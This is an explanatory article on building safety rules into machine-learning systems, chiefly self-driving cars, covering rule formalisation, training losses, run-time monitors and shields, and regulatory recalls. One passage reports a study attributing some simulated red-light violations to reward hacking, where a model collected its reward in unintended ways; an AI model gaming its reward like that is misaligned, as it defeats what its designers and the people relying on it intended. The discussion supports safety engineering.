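# Safety-critical rules in machine-learning systems: training them in, enforcing them at run time, and showing that they are met

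## Where a safety rule can sit in a learned system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Aircraft controls, train brakes, ventilators and chemical plants are long-standing examples. Engineers now use machine learning in such systems, for example to recognise objects on a road or read medical scans. They often know beforehand a few things the system must never do, and can write each as a one-sentence rule. But a learned system gets its behaviour from data, so it has no obvious place for a written rule. Developers have found four places to put one, which differ a good deal in what they can guarantee.

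### Requirements, rules and learned models

The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates for that use. A hazard is a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. The textbook chapter *Safety* (last updated in 2024) gives the example of a delivery robot that travels too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. A safety requirement states what a system must or must not do so that a known hazard stays acceptably unlikely.

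Some requirements, such as "drive considerately", are hard to word precisely. Others take the form of a rule, which has a condition (its trigger) and a consequence, both of which a machine can check. An example is "if a pedestrian is in the path, do not accelerate".

An expert system is software that makes decisions by applying explicit rules, which people have written, to stated facts. Its rule engine finds the rules that apply and carries out the one with the highest priority. Given the fact that a pedestrian is in the path, the engine withholds the throttle every time, and an engineer can see why. But the engine cannot find the pedestrian in a camera image. In a modern system, that fact usually comes from a learned perception component, which turns raw input into the facts the rules refer to.

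To build a trained model, developers collect examples, such as street images with the pedestrians marked, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters (millions or billions of numbers) to reduce a loss function, which measures the model's errors on those examples. This happens at training time. The model is later used at run time, also called inference time. The algorithm seldom brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training examples does not guarantee low loss on new ones. The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, which is excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems can reach under existing standards. The first rate is per image and the second is normally per hour of operation, but the gap is too large for any choice of units to close.

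### How a good average hides a broken rule

Suppose a pedestrian stands in the car's path in one frame out of a thousand. A model that accelerates in all of those frames and drives perfectly in the rest is right 99.9 percent of the time. If training counts all frames equally, correcting the fault improves the overall result very little. The National Academies describe this as a general tendency of statistical learning, which reaches a low overall error by trading performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones.

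Test scores can have the same weakness. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), which concerns motion planning under a catalogue of 25 driving rules, computes compliance with a rule as 100 × (1 − V/T), where V is the number of time steps at which the car breaks the rule and T is the total number of time steps, including those at which the rule does not apply. If a rule applies in 1 percent of steps and the car breaks it every time, the car scores 99. The measure is adequate for that paper, which only compares two planners on the same scenarios. For a safety claim, the denominator has to be the number of cases in which the rule applies. The residual violation rate is the share of those cases in which the whole system still breaks the rule.

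Accurate models can still break known rules often. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) used 22 driving videos in which annotators had labelled each road user or traffic light with its type, action and location. They wrote 243 logical rules about which labels can go together, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and trained six leading video models on the labels alone. More than 90 percent of the predictions broke at least one rule, and a more accurate model could break rules more often than a less accurate one. Missing locations probably account for a good part of these violations, because one rule requires a location for everything except traffic lights.

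A medical experiment avoids that complication. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) predicted the risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten for participants in the health study UK Biobank, fitting a separate model for each horizon. A person's risk within six years cannot be lower than their risk within five. Logistic regression and random forests, two fairly simple methods, broke this rule at least once for about 20 percent of patients. Neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, broke it for over 99 percent. The random forests had the fewest violations but were the least accurate of the four at the five-year horizon. The researchers concede that errors of this kind would probably do little direct harm. Still, the results show that models can break even a very simple requirement when nothing in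 the fitting ties their predictions together.

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) places traffic signs on real street layouts in a driving simulator and creates situations in which obeying the sign requires a decision, for example by making the forbidden road the shortest way to the destination. Standard planners both obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9 to 9.0 percent of cases. These planners had no explicit access to the traffic rules, so the result mostly shows that ordinary driving skill does not include reading signs. Writing a planner as a set of rules ensures compliance only with those rules. IDM, a car-following model among the planners tested, consists of hand-written rules about other traffic and has none about signs.

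*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the pedestrian rule. It tests two learned driving models on 100 simulated routes with roadworks, jaywalking pedestrians or people hidden from view. One of the models, LEAD, scored 94.70 on a standard benchmark but only 39.95 on these routes. In one scene, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. The child appears on LEAD's camera 1.2 seconds before impact, and the model alternates between braking and accelerating until it hits the child at 20.7 km/h. Only ten of the routes involve jaywalking, too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, but the scene shows that a model with a high benchmark score can still take the forbidden action.

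### The four places

Developers can put the rule into the training signal, meaning the examples, loss function or rewards from which the model learns. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) takes this approach with rules from the UK Highway Code. A symbolic reasoner, software that applies written rules to facts, scores the model's driving between −1 and +1 on each rule. These scores are used in the reward during a stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A rule trained in this way shapes the model's parameters, but no part of the system checks it once training ends.

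A model's output layer is the last step of its computation, which turns internal numbers into an answer. Developers can build this layer so that it cannot produce an answer that breaks the rule. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia and colleagues did this by changing each inadmissible set of labels into an admissible one. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) build in a layer that guarantees that the output meets affine constraints for every input. These are linear limits on the output numbers, such as a ceiling on acceleration that falls as the gap ahead shrinks. The layer is trained together with the rest of the network, because a correction added only after training may give needlessly poor answers. An output layer acts on each output at run time, and often during training as well.

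A safety rule can sit in separate software that runs alongside the model without changing it. A run-time monitor checks the model's inputs or outputs during use and can raise an alarm or intervene. A monitor that only raises an alarm does not enforce the rule, because compliance then depends on whoever hears it. A shield is a monitor that blocks or replaces an action that would break a formal rule, for instance by switching to a safe fallback such as braking to a halt. Rule engines have served as safety monitors since well before today's neural networks. The chapter *Safety* recommends controls outside the model on the grounds that developers should treat every learned model as an unreliable component, however accurate it is.

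Limits on where a system may be used keep it out of situations that trigger unsafe behaviour, but do not change the behaviour itself. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has used such limits as a stopgap. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a recall letter from the American road-safety regulator, covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow down and then drive into standing water because of their software. While Waymo worked on a remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. A month later, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) recorded a similar step, a restriction on freeway driving until new software could detect and avoid closed construction zones. Such limits reduce the service available. They also may not be applied correctly if the system itself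 must judge whether it is inside its permitted conditions. If it uses a learned component to judge fog or rain, that judgement will contain errors too, as the National Academies point out.

| Place | When it acts | Encourages or enforces | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Training time | Encourages | The reward for obeying outweighing the gain from disobeying |
| Output layer | Run time, often training time too | Enforces | A rule the layer can express; correct facts |
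| Separate run-time software | Run time; a shield can also act in training | Enforces, if it can block or replace actions | Correct facts; a fallback that is in fact safe |
| Limits on use | Before and during operation | Enforces, by avoiding the trigger | Knowing reliably when conditions fall outside the limits |

### Encouraging and enforcing

The third column matters most for safety. A rule in the training signal is a soft constraint, meaning that training rewards the model for following it but the model can still break it. In the simplest form, the algorithm minimises the task loss plus a weight λ times a penalty for breaking the rule. If breaking the rule lowers the task loss by more than λ times the penalty, breaking it gives a lower total. A larger λ penalises violations more heavily but may reduce performance elsewhere. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) states that soft penalties leave this trade-off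 open and cannot in general guarantee zero violations.

A penalty also discourages exactly what it measures, which may differ from what its designers meant to discourage. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), simulated cars received a penalty for crossing a stop line while its light was red. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by one model and attributed about 84 percent to lights that changed after the car had crossed the line, and the other 16 percent to reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward in a way nobody intended. An earlier system, Gigaflow, had very few red-light violations although its reward was, as far as the researchers knew, very similar.

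Trade-offs between goals also occur on real roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. The software also had the goal of not impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. After an update changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes classified the waiting car as being in the way and moved it. Waymo did not state which parts of the software were learned, so the case doesn't prove anything about training penalties, but it does show that a rule can be broken when it is one consideration among several. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

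Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 23 illegal passes, some of them after the recall (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo pointed to thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, so the rate may well have been low, but that did not satisfy regulators. NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, since most of the incidents came after it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

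A hard constraint is built into the system so that, under stated assumptions, its output cannot break the rule, whatever the model would gain by doing so. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) also distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper on combining learned models with explicit logic. They note that enforcement assumes that the formal rule captures what people wanted and that the facts that reach it are right. A layer that forbids "red and green" will never output both, but it can still output "green" for a red light. Likewise, a shield could have stopped LEAD from accelerating towards the child only if some component had reported the child. Enforcement also makes a wrong or overly strict rule bind in every case, including those where breaking it would have been sensible.

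A small example helps compare the four places. Let P stand for "a pedestrian is in the path" and A for "accelerate". The rule is "if P, then not A". Given a scene, a model assigns P a probability of 0.7 and A a probability of 0.6. Developers commonly turn such probabilities into decisions by accepting whatever lies above a threshold, often 0.5. Both probabilities are above 0.5, so the model's output is that a pedestrian is in the path and that the car should accelerate, which breaks the rule.

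For this rule, and any other they can write down, developers must decide where the rule should go and how to show that the finished system meets it. An assessor must be able to accept that evidence as part of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

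## Turning a safety requirement into a rule that can be checked

The rule "if P, then not A" is short because it leaves P undefined. In practice, developers have to decide how near a pedestrian must be to count as in the path, which sensor detects this, and what the car does when the sensor's reading is uncertain. These decisions determine what the rule protects against, and developers can make most of them before they train a model.

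### From a hazard to a formal rule

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out every step from safety requirement to checkable rule for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects ahead and estimates the time to collision, and a learned component uses the camera image to classify whether an object is a pedestrian.

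The team drafted a system requirement and then held a hazard workshop that identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team called ghost braking. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The team therefore wrote a requirement for the learned component to address each hazard and added numerical targets. The last row of the table is a rule a developer could write for the brakes on this basis.

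| Step | Wording, shortened | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | SMIRK misses a pedestrian, or brakes for a ghost | Hazards nobody at the workshop thought of |
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | "Imminent" has no value yet |
| Requirements on the learned component | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar reports under 4 seconds to collision; reject input unlike the training data | Pedestrians the radar does not report; ghosts that do resemble the training data |
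| Performance targets | Among others, miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres | The word "all" |
| Formal rule | If time to collision is under 4 seconds, the component reports a pedestrian and the input looks familiar, brake | Pedestrians the component misses or the familiarity check rejects |

The targets are sufficient only if the limits on use cap the car's speed. Several of them apply within 80 metres, which a car covers in four seconds at 72 km/h. Above that speed, the car reaches the four-second limit for a standing pedestrian while it is still more than 80 metres away, and the team set no target for that distance.

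A brake controller could follow the rule in the last row perfectly and still hit someone. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) call a system safe if it does what it is supposed to do under foreseeable conditions (correctness), if people have properly captured what it is supposed to do (intent), and if it causes no unacceptable harm (acceptability). Testing a controller against its formal rule addresses only correctness. Everything in the right-hand column of the table concerns intent and acceptability.

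### Three ways to write a rule

Prioritised if-then rules are the form that expert systems use. Take two rules in order of priority:

1. If a pedestrian is in the path, brake.
2. If the light is green, drive on.

When a pedestrian crosses on a green light, both rules apply and the rule engine carries out rule 1. People can read such lists without training. The drawback is that no rule can be fully understood on its own, since the engine follows rule 2 only when no pedestrian is in the path. In a list of two hundred rules, adding one near the top can change the effect of many others.

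Propositional logic joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". The rule "if P, then not A" is equivalent to "not P, or not A", so it is violated only when P and A are both true. First-order logic adds objects and the phrase "for every", so that one formula covers any number of people: ∀x (pedestrian(x) ∧ in_path(x) → ¬accelerate). An if-then rule in a rule engine runs from condition to conclusion, but a logical formula only restricts which combinations are allowed. If an output contains both a pedestrian in the path and acceleration, software that repairs it can satisfy the formula by withdrawing the acceleration or by deleting the pedestrian from the output. Developers have to specify separately which of the two may change.

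Temporal logic adds operators for time, such as G ("at every moment from now on"), F ("at some later moment") and O ("at some earlier moment"). Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, write the German stop-sign rule roughly like this:

G( passes_stop_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light → O( G[0, 3 s]( line_ahead ∧ standstill ) ) )

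Whenever the car passes the line, it must already have stood still in front of it for three seconds. The researchers chose metric temporal logic, whose operators can carry a time interval, because ordinary linear temporal logic can put events in order but cannot state a duration. The difference matters less in software that works in fixed time steps, where three seconds becomes a number of steps. *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on driving decisions by large language models, notes that existing tools can convert metric rules into a linear temporal logic for finite recordings.

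### What "safe distance" means in metres

Traffic law is vague partly on purpose. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence, whereas an automated car records its surroundings and can apply exact rules. To formalize a rule, they extract it from statutes and court decisions, restate it in precise ordinary language that lawyers can review, define the measurable terms it needs, and combine those terms in a formula.

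Under German law, the gap to the vehicle ahead must generally be large enough for the driver to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The researchers turn this into a minimum distance:

d = v²/(2b) − u²/(2c) + v·t

Here v is the car's speed and b its strongest braking, u and c are the same quantities for the vehicle ahead, and t is the reaction time. The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is the distance the vehicle ahead travels while it brakes, and the third is the distance the car covers before it reacts.

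For their evaluation, the researchers set b to 10 m/s², c to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 108 km/h (30 m/s), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. It rises to 32 metres with a reaction time of one second, and to 43 metres if, in addition, the car can brake at only 8 m/s². The formula is exact, but its users choose the values, and a poor choice can make the "safe distance" almost four times too short. The researchers also rely on this rule to cover bad weather, which works only if someone adjusts the braking values when the road is wet.

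The researchers also define other vague terms numerically. A "slightly higher speed" is a difference of less than 20 km/h, and a car is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. For stop signs, the legal text they quote only requires the driver to stop and give way. The formula adds parameters for where the car must stop (within one metre before the line) and when it counts as stationary (below 0.1 m/s). It also sets a minimum stop of three seconds, so a driver who stops completely for two seconds violates the formula but probably not the law.

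### Exceptions, conflicts and gaps

When another car cuts in, the driver behind can lose a safe distance through no fault of their own. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore apply the distance rule to a vehicle ahead in the same lane unless that vehicle began to cut in within the last three seconds. In the plain-language version, the car behind must restore the distance within that time. The formula, however, imposes no requirement during that time, so a car that accelerated into the gap would not break the rule until the three seconds were over. Another rule has to cover that interval.

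Exceptions can also go into the consequence. The interstate rule against driving faster than traffic on the left allows it if the left lane is congested and the difference in speed is slight, or if a broad marking separates the lanes. Another solution is to give rules priorities. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work that did this for overtaking rules in Queensland. Writing exceptions into a rule makes it longer, but a reviewer can then judge it without knowing all the other rules.

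Two rules conflict when both apply and no action satisfies both. Careful definitions can sometimes prevent this. The interstate rules, for example, forbid both speeding and driving so slowly that the car impedes traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues count a car as too slow only when its speed is below the lowest applicable speed limit by a margin of 54 km/h, so there is always a speed that meets both rules.

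The researchers derive each car's priority number at an intersection from the traffic signs. For a car going straight on, a priority road has the value 5, an ordinary road without signs 3, a give-way sign 2 and a stop sign 1. The car with the higher number goes first, and if the numbers are equal, the car on the right does. If four cars reach an unsigned crossing at the same moment, each has another on its right, so all four obey the rules by waiting, possibly for ever. The researchers acknowledge that right of way can be undetermined in this case.

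They also state that their intersection rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, among other things, and assume an unobstructed view. A car could therefore follow all of these rules and still hit a pedestrian. Such omissions are normal in this field. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, compared published work with the rules they identified in a legal analysis and found no comprehensive formal set.

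### Checking the rules without a model

A rule base is consistent if it leaves at least one permitted action in every situation that can occur. A solver, a program that searches for values that make formulas true, can test this by looking for a situation in which the rules exclude every action. Suppose a car can accelerate, hold its speed or brake, and has two rules: "if a pedestrian is in the path, brake" and "if another vehicle is following too closely, do not brake". The solver will find that no action is permitted when both conditions are true, and the engineers then have to decide which rule takes priority. Testing only whether both rules can hold at once would miss this conflict, because they do hold on an empty road. Ten true-or-false triggers give 1,024 situations, which a person could still list, but fifty give about 10¹⁵, which is too many to list by hand.

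Rules for moving machines need a further check, because a permitted action can lead to a situation in which no permitted action remains. A car that approaches a blind corner too fast may not break any rule about pedestrians until somebody steps out. Rueß and Burton write the check for emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is a set of known safe states. Braking from any state in S must lead to a state in S.

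A rule base is complete if every situation within its scope has a rule or a stated default. A solver can search for situations that no rule covers, but only among those that the rules' vocabulary can describe. If the vocabulary has no term for cyclists, the search will not reveal that a cyclist rule is missing. Finding missing terms takes hazard analysis, accident reports and people who know the domain. Rueß and Burton doubt that anyone can completely specify correct behaviour in advance for a system in an open environment, so completeness is always relative to a written list of situations.

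Simple test cases catch mistakes that experts overlook. In the interstate paper, a car brakes unnecessarily if and only if "its acceleration is below zero" implies one of two further conditions. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so the printed formula classifies a car that is speeding up as braking unnecessarily. The researchers presumably meant "and" rather than "implies", and their software cannot have used the printed formula, since about 95 percent of the recorded vehicles passed. Testing the formula on a car accelerating on an empty road would have exposed the mistake.

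The formulas can also be checked against recorded traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their interstate rules on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles. About 63 percent kept the safe distance, 78 percent kept to the speed limits and 37 percent obeyed all the rules tested. People may drive badly, or the formulas may be stricter than the law in practice, and we cannot tell which from the recordings alone. All the vehicles passed the rule on forming an emergency lane, but none of the recorded situations called for one, so the result shows only that the formula raised no false alarms. For the intersection rules, the researchers added hand-made scenarios for every rule.

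### A signal for every term

A system can check a rule only against the information it has. For the safe-distance rule, the car can measure its own speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, and it can get the lanes from a map. It cannot measure how hard that vehicle can brake, so the designers must assume a value. If they list the source of every term, whether a sensor, map, record or assumption, they can see early on which rules the system cannot support.

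Some terms in rules refer to the future. One interstate rule forbids moving into the right-hand lane if a vehicle on the access ramp is about to join it. Software that analyses a recording can check later in the recording whether the vehicle joined. A moving car has to predict whether the vehicle will join, so its check of the rule is only as reliable as that prediction.

Facts can also be missing. A hospital rule such as "if the patient is allergic to penicillin, do not prescribe it" depends on the allergy record. If the software reads an empty field as "no allergy", the rule will not block penicillin for patients whose allergy status is unknown. Each term therefore needs a third value, "unknown", and the rule must specify what happens when a term has that value. The distance rule in Maierhofer and colleagues' work covers only vehicles within sensor range. To allow for what lies beyond that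 range, another rule limits the car to a speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see.

A learned component may also give a term in the rule the wrong meaning. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both call for the same action, the model may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, and its decisions will still look correct. If developers then reuse the component in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, the vehicle may drive on when it should stop for a person. To catch this error, testers have to check whether each term matches what is actually in the scene, as well as whether the final decision is correct.

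### Requirements that need performance targets

"Safe distance" is a vague term, but it depends on quantities that a car can measure or assume, so experts can agree on a formula for it. People rarely disagree about whether something is a pedestrian, but nobody can write down the condition that an image's pixels must meet to show one. "Recognise pedestrians reliably" therefore cannot become an exact rule. Developers have to split it into an exact rule for what the system must do once it has recognised a pedestrian, and a measurable target for how often it recognises pedestrians.

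It matters whether a target is set per image, per sequence of images or per approach to a pedestrian. SMIRK's camera component processes ten images a second. One of its targets is that, in 99 percent of five-image sequences, it misses a pedestrian in at most one image. Suppose the component misses 7 percent of images, independently of one another. It would then miss two or more in about 4 percent of sequences, four times the permitted share. If its misses always came in runs of five, the share would be 7 percent. The average miss rate per image is therefore a poor guide to whether the car will see a given person in time. For the braking rule, the most useful number is the share of approaches in which the component fails to report the pedestrian early enough. Even if the brakes always follow the rule, the residual violation rate cannot be lower than that share.

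Developers also need to justify the target they choose. Borg and colleagues took their 93 percent accuracy target from an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) and checked it empirically. That is reasonable for a demonstrator that its makers say must never run in a real vehicle. For a product, developers would have to derive the target from the tolerable rate of injury, how often pedestrians appear and how often the driver would intervene.

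### Approval and records

The person who writes the formula should not be the only one to approve it. An expert in the rule's source, such as a traffic lawyer or a clinician, can judge whether the plain-language version is faithful. A safety engineer has to confirm that the rule still controls the hazard, and whoever is responsible for the sensors or records has to confirm that every term has a corresponding signal. For SMIRK's requirements, Borg and colleagues assigned each reviewer a perspective that matched their expertise. The reviewers read the document alone, compared findings at a meeting and later checked that the problems they had raised were resolved.

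Lawyers who approve a rule in ordinary language have not approved the formula derived from it, and the unnecessary-braking slip occurs in that translation. Reviewers who do not read logic can instead check the formula's result on concrete scenarios. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, narrow the gap with a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs. They write the traffic rules in abstract form, derive a verified, measurable definition of each term, and generate monitoring code from the result. The proofs guard against slips between the abstract rule and the code, but lawyers still have to judge whether the abstract rule matches the law.

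Each rule also needs a record that links it to its source. Maierhofer and colleagues list the statute, and where relevant the legal commentary, beside every interstate formula. *EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) links twelve clinical rules to the guideline clauses behind them, although a review by cancer specialists was still pending. A full record would also include the plain-language version of the rule, the parameters and the reasons for them, the signal behind each term, the test scenarios and the names of those who approved the rule. Engineers could use these records to find the affected rules when a law or guideline changes. They could also check who approved a change to a parameter. For example, shortening the assumed reaction time from one second to 0.3 seconds cuts the safe distance at 108 km/h from 32 metres to 11.

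## Teaching the rule through data, losses and rewards

Once experts have approved the rule "if a pedestrian is in the path, do not accelerate", developers can teach it to the model during training by changing the examples, the loss function or, in reinforcement learning, the reward. All three methods produce soft constraints, and how much they help depends on seemingly minor details, such as which formula turns the rule into a number.

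### More examples of the trigger

The simplest method changes the data and leaves the loss function alone. Suppose again that one frame in a thousand shows a pedestrian in the path. Developers can record more such frames, repeat existing ones (oversampling), or multiply the model's errors on them by a weight. A weight of 100 raises the pedestrian frames' share of the total weight from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent.

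Weighting also distorts the model's probabilities. If a certain kind of blurred shape is a pedestrian one time in a hundred, the odds are 1 to 99. Giving pedestrian frames a weight of 100 changes the odds to 100 to 99, so a well-fitted model will output a probability of about 50 percent. The car may then brake for shapes that are nearly always harmless, a hazard that SMIRK's developers listed as ghost braking. Developers who know the weight can correct the model's odds by dividing them by it.

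Repeating or weighting frames doesn't add new pedestrians. If the data show thirty people, all in daylight, the model just trains on the same thirty more often. A model that imitates recorded drivers will also learn their violations, and most vehicles in the German motorway recordings broke at least one of the formal rules.

### Turning the rule into a loss

Developers can instead add the rule itself to the loss function. Training adjusts a model using gradients, which measure how much the loss changes when a number in the model changes slightly. A verdict of "broken" or "not broken" has no useful gradient, because it stays the same as the model's probabilities change and flips only when they cross a threshold. Developers therefore need a formula that turns the rule into a number that changes gradually with those probabilities.

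Semantic loss, which dates from 2018, is based on the probability that the output obeys the rule. In the running example, the model gives "pedestrian in the path" (P) a probability of 0.7 and "accelerate" (A) a probability of 0.6. If the two are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

- pedestrian, accelerate: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- pedestrian, do not accelerate: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
- no pedestrian, accelerate: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
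- no pedestrian, do not accelerate: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

Only the first breaks the rule, so the probability of obeying it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln 0.58 ≈ 0.545. It is zero when the model is certain to obey and grows without limit as the probability of obeying approaches zero.

Fuzzy logic treats 0.7 and 0.6 as degrees of truth and has several competing formulas for "and", "or" and "if-then". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) derives the slopes of many of these formulas. In the Łukasiewicz version, "if a, then c" is true to the degree min(1 − a + c, 1). Here a is P and c is "do not accelerate", or 1 − A, so the rule is true to the degree min(2 − P − A, 1) = 0.7. Training uses the shortfall from full truth, P + A − 1 = 0.3, as the loss.

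| Loss for "if P, then not A" | Value at P = 0.7, A = 0.6 | Slope for P | Slope for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss, −ln(1 − PA) | 0.545 | 1.03 | 1.21 |
| Product, PA | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz, max(P + A − 1, 0) | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel minimum, min(P, A) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Gödel implication, A if P + A > 1, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

In ordinary probability, 0.3 and 0.6 are also the lowest and highest possible chances that both P and A occur, given that P has probability 0.7 and A has probability 0.6. The chance is 0.42 if they are independent. A good driving model should not treat them as independent, since whether it accelerates should depend on whether it has found a pedestrian.

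A real rule covers many frames, so how developers combine them also matters. Van Krieken and colleagues show that the Łukasiewicz formula for "all n statements are true" has a nonzero gradient in only 1/n! of possible cases, or one in 120 for five statements. The minimum formula gives a gradient only for the worst frame. Summing logarithms over frames, as developers do when they sum semantic loss, avoids both problems.

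### Obeying the rule by missing the pedestrian

The slopes in the first row of the table come from differentiating −ln(1 − PA). The slope for P is A/(1 − PA) = 0.6/0.58 ≈ 1.03, and the slope for A is P/(1 − PA) = 0.7/0.58 ≈ 1.21. Both are positive, so training lowers both probabilities. If it lowers each one by a tenth of its slope, A falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and P from 0.7 to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the car no longer accelerates, but the model also assigns a lower probability to there being a pedestrian. The loss would also be zero if P fell to zero, even if the car still accelerated.

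Labels can counteract this. If an annotator has marked the pedestrian, the usual detection loss is −ln P, whose slope at 0.7 is −1.43. This raises P more strongly than the rule loss lowers it, as long as the weight λ on the rule loss is below about 1.38. Above that, the combined loss lowers the probability of a pedestrian the annotator has marked. In an unlabelled frame, there is no detection loss to offset the rule loss. This is a serious drawback, because learning from unlabelled data is one of the main attractions of rule losses.

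Van Krieken and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity with the rule "all ravens are black". If a model reports a raven that is not black, it may be wrong about the colour or about the bird. Most things that are not black are not ravens, so "not a raven" is usually the better correction. Similarly, most road frames that call for acceleration contain no pedestrian, so dropping a doubtful pedestrian detection may improve average accuracy. But this correction is wrong for a safety rule, because in the few cases where the pedestrian is real, the car may hit them.

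For this reason, a formula that is poor for accuracy may be good for safety. The Gödel implication never changes P. Van Krieken and colleagues consider it a poor choice because it corrects the conclusion even when the condition is almost certainly false. With P at 0.1 and A at 1, it pushes acceleration down at full strength, which would make a car overcautious. The minimum formula looks identical in the table, but it acts on whichever probability is lower. If P were 0.55, it would reduce P and leave A alone, so the model would learn to miss the pedestrians it was least sure of.

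Developers can also keep semantic loss and treat P as a constant when they compute gradients, so that the rule acts directly only on A. This does not fully protect detection, because P and A usually depend on the same earlier layers of the network. Whichever formula they choose, developers need to measure the share of pedestrians missed before and after they add the rule loss, because rule violations can also fall when the network detects fewer pedestrians.

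### What rule losses achieved in experiments

The driving-video experiment *ROAD-R* tested rule losses on a fairly realistic task. Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 rules, of which 214 forbid a pair of labels. Two others only require labels to be present. One requires an agent, and the other requires a location for every agent except traffic lights. Without a rule loss, more than 90 percent of predictions broke at least one rule at every decision threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, rising to 99 percent at 0.9. A typical prediction broke about two rules. A model that output no labels would break exactly the two rules about presence, which fits the earlier explanation that many violations were missing labels. However, all six models also sometimes labelled a traffic light as both red and green.

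The researchers then added a rule loss, α × Σ(1 − t), where t is the fuzzy truth of each rule and α is the weight. They tried three fuzzy logics and weights of 1, 10 and 100. The Łukasiewicz version raised one model's precision score from 30.78 to 31.78 and another's from 30.49 to 31.63, but lowered a third's from 28.79 to 28.47. These are the best results from the three weights, so some of the gain may come from having three attempts. The share of predictions that broke a rule did not fall significantly in any version. This may be because a model can satisfy the 214 prohibitions by predicting fewer labels, but doing so breaks the two rules about presence. To eliminate violations, the researchers had to correct the outputs after prediction.

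Training a network to follow a rule can also make it less accurate. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the rule that changing the pixels by up to 0.3 must not change any output by more than 0.05. It compared a fuzzy-logic loss with DL2, a loss designed for training neural networks. In a deliberate search for inputs that break the rule, both networks satisfied it in about 92 percent of cases. But the DL2 network recognised 97 percent of the digits, while the fuzzy-logic network recognised only 86 percent.

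The weight on the rule loss makes such comparisons harder because, as *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) found, it strongly affects the results and is difficult to tune. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) avoids tuning the weight by hand by setting it so that the rule loss and the prediction loss have gradients of similar size. The paper compares DL2, four fuzzy logics, a version of signal temporal logic (STL) and its own quantitative linear logic (QLL). For each example, the training procedure searched nearby for inputs that broke the rule, then trained the model on them.

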